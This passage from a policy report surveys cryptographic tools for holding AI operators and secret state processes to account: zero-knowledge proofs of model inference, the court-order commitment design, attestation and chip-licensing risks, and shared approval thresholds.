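A company that agreed to supply proofs would also have to make them a routine part of its work. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, present ZKMLOps, software that manages this process. In their main example, a financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit scores come from an approved model:

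1. The auditor sends a formal request. The institution's engineers write down what they will prove, which model it concerns, which proof system they will use and what that system's weaknesses are.
2. The software hashes everything that defines the calculation, including the weights and the lookup tables. Any later change to them invalidates the earlier proofs.
3. The institution and the auditor agree on a set of approved inputs, and the institution publishes its Merkle root.
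4. The institution proves that the committed model produced a given score from one of these inputs, and sends the proof to the auditor.
5. The auditor combines it with other evidence, such as where the inputs came from and which model is actually in use, before deciding whether the institution complies.

With the written record from the first step, an auditor who reopens the case years later can see why the engineers chose a proof system and whether it is still secure. In the example, the engineers accept a proof system that a large quantum computer could break, because they expect the proof to matter for only five to ten years.

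On a desktop computer, generating a proof for a small network trained on German credit data took 0.74 seconds, and checking it took 0.15 seconds. The management software added about half a second to each audit, which is a large share of the time for a tiny model but negligible for a big one. For simple credit models, computing time is no longer a good reason to refuse to provide proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs when an auditor questions a particular decision and may want to check it again months later. For a constant stream of decisions, they recommend sampling or attested hardware.

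They acknowledge that the institution could still run a different model for its customers, and compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently during emissions tests. They have not yet tested the system in a real company.

### What vendors offer today

Most companies rent their language models, so they can supply only the evidence their vendor provides. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reviewed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none offered proofs of inference or signed its safety or capability test results in a way that outsiders could verify. It estimated that proofs of inference for the largest models were roughly five to ten years away. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic released its FlashProve software two months later. But FlashProve proves runs of a model that anyone can download, and customers of a commercial service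 still need the vendor to produce the proof.

The review attributes the lack of attested answers to vendors' product decisions, since the technology exists. A large customer might therefore get attested answers by insisting on them.

Vendors use cryptography to check their customers. Anthropic and Google sign the record of a model's reasoning before sending it out. When the customer's software sends the record back to continue a task, the vendor can tell whether anyone has altered it. For one of its Gemini models, Google rejects a request if a required signature is missing. These signatures are a sensible protection against tampering, but they give the customer no evidence of which model wrote the reasoning.

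The outlook is worse for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated physical inspection as the only ready-to-use way to verify what a developer has done. Inspectors can visit a data centre now, but they can't watch it continuously.

### Holding a secret state process to account

Governments are harder to check than companies, because they can run their own machines and keep their activities secret by law. *Beyond Training* rated twenty ways of overseeing models while they run against an operator with a state's resources, and found none adequate and seventeen inadequate. Much therefore depends on whether separate institutions within the state can check one another.

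Frankle, Park, Goldwasser and colleagues designed such a system for American courts in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). Federal judges issue thousands of orders each year that let investigators obtain people's electronic records. Many stay sealed, and the technology companies that receive them are often forbidden to tell the customer. Some secrecy is necessary, since a suspect who knew about an order could destroy evidence, but it also prevents the public from seeing how often the government uses these powers. Smith, the judge in the Houston case, had suggested that courts publish a cover sheet with basic facts about each order.

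The cryptographic version works roughly like this:

1. When a judge signs an order, the court publishes a commitment to it in a public log.
2. The investigators publish a commitment to the request they send to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request stays within what the judge allowed.
3. The company publishes a commitment to its response, and can prove that it handed over only what the request covered.
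4. Judges split their figures into secret shares and distribute them among the twelve regional courts of appeals. These courts use multi-party computation to produce national totals without revealing any single case.
5. When a court unseals an order, anyone can check it against the original commitment.

Courts can choose how much each proof reveals. A proof might show only that a valid order exists, or it might also show what type of data the order covers. Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and found that it was fast enough for the whole federal court system.

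The design is strongest where institutions with different interests keep separate records. Suppose each order goes to one company, the courts report 1,000 orders, and the companies report 1,040 requests. Somebody has to explain the other 40. If a single agency kept both records, it could leave the same 40 out of each. Investigators could also avoid the system by obtaining data without an order, for example by buying it. The proofs would all still be valid if a judge approved every application without reading it.

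The 2018 paper describes a prototype, and it is unclear whether any court has adopted the system since. Adoption would have required courts to run new software and investigators to accept closer scrutiny. As with the insurer, the system would constrain the people who would have to introduce it.

### How the same tools can strengthen the operator

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway wrote that cryptography "rearranges power" and urged his colleagues to ask who gains from their designs. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, which lets people encrypt a message using only the recipient's name or email address. This is convenient, but a central authority creates everyone's secret keys, so it can read everyone's messages.

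Attestation raises the same concern, because a company can use it to check a customer's device before providing a service, just as a customer can use it to check the company's server before sending her data. A bank might refuse to serve a customer who has replaced the manufacturer's software on her phone, even if the replacement is safer. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, users' devices accept only server software that Apple has approved. This protects users from a rogue data centre, but also prevents anyone from offering them an alternative without Apple's consent.

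Some proposals would apply this kind of control to AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a chip with an allowance of computation that runs down as it works. To renew the allowance, an authority signs a licence that includes a random number generated by the chip, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Without a renewal, the chip stops working or, in another design, drops to 1% of its normal speed. Governments could use this to enforce limits on dangerous training. But whoever holds the signing key could also shut down another country's hospitals or newspapers that relied on these chips, and the review predicts that many states will reject the idea for that reason.

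Encryption can also shield an operator from scrutiny. *Denied by Design?* (2023), by the legal scholar Michael Veale, examines how this affects people's rights to obtain their data from encrypted systems, which researchers and campaigners have used to find out how companies treat people. If a company designs its system so that it cannot read the data or tell whose it is, it may have nothing useful to hand over, and European data protection law largely excuses it from such requests. The company can still design the software that decides what each person sees. Such a system gives users real privacy but also deprives researchers of a source of evidence about the company.

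A designer could have the customer's device store a readable copy of her inputs, the decision and the proof, in a format that she can give to a researcher or a lawyer. The company would learn nothing more about her, and its encryption would no longer prevent others from studying its decisions.

Finally, a valid certificate can make a harmful system look respectable. X's blue checkmarks are a simple example of a misleading badge, because X began selling them after people had learned to read them as a sign that it had verified an account. Cook and Chan report that regulators considered the design deceptive and thought it could expose users to scams.

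An insurer could gain similarly by printing "cryptographically verified" on its refusal letters. Suppose it wrongly refuses 5,000 customers, and 10% of them would normally appeal and win $2,000 each, which costs the insurer $1 million. If half of those 500 saw the label and decided an appeal was hopeless, the insurer would save $500,000. So it might volunteer a proof after all, provided it could choose what statement to prove. The insurer should explain in the letter, in plain words, what the proof covers and what it leaves out.

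### Open checks and shared approval

The most basic safeguard is to let people check proofs with software that the operator does not control. A customer who sees a green tick in the insurer's own app is trusting the app. If the proof format were published, a consumer group could write its own checker, and a disagreement between two independent checkers would reveal an error in one of them. Hardware needs the same openness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for the part of a chip that other security checks depend on. Outsiders can inspect these designs, but they still need a way to confirm that the factory followed them.

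Owners should also be able to approve software for their own machines. Many personal computers already let them add their own keys to those the machine accepts at startup. The computer can still attest truthfully to what it is running, and each service can decide whether to trust it, instead of the manufacturer deciding for everyone.

When central approval is unavoidable, several bodies can share it. Suppose there are five approvers, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt or under pressure. The table compares three approval rules.

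| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt approvers can authorise something | Chance that they can block something |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five approvers to agree makes a wrongful approval very unlikely, but it lets any one of them block an approval that should be granted. A majority rule is safer overall, as long as the approvers are independent. Five agencies that answer to the same minister could all give in to the same pressure.

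The number of signatures required should also depend on the decision. Shutting down other people's machines should require several, because one corrupt official could do great harm. Demanding evidence from an operator should require only one, because an unnecessary audit does far less harm than a missed abuse. For AI chips, researchers have suggested requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve a large training run. But nobody has built a prototype, and they have not decided who would hold the keys or what would happen if one government stopped replying.

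Outsiders also need a say in the specification, because even an independent checker can check the wrong statement. Before certifying a model, a regulator could publish a draft specification and invite objections from customers, consumer groups and competitors. Competitors would have the expertise to spot a test that makes the model look better than it is, and a commercial reason to point it out. They would also have an incentive to ask for tests that suit their own models, so the regulator would have to make the final choice and publish its reasons.
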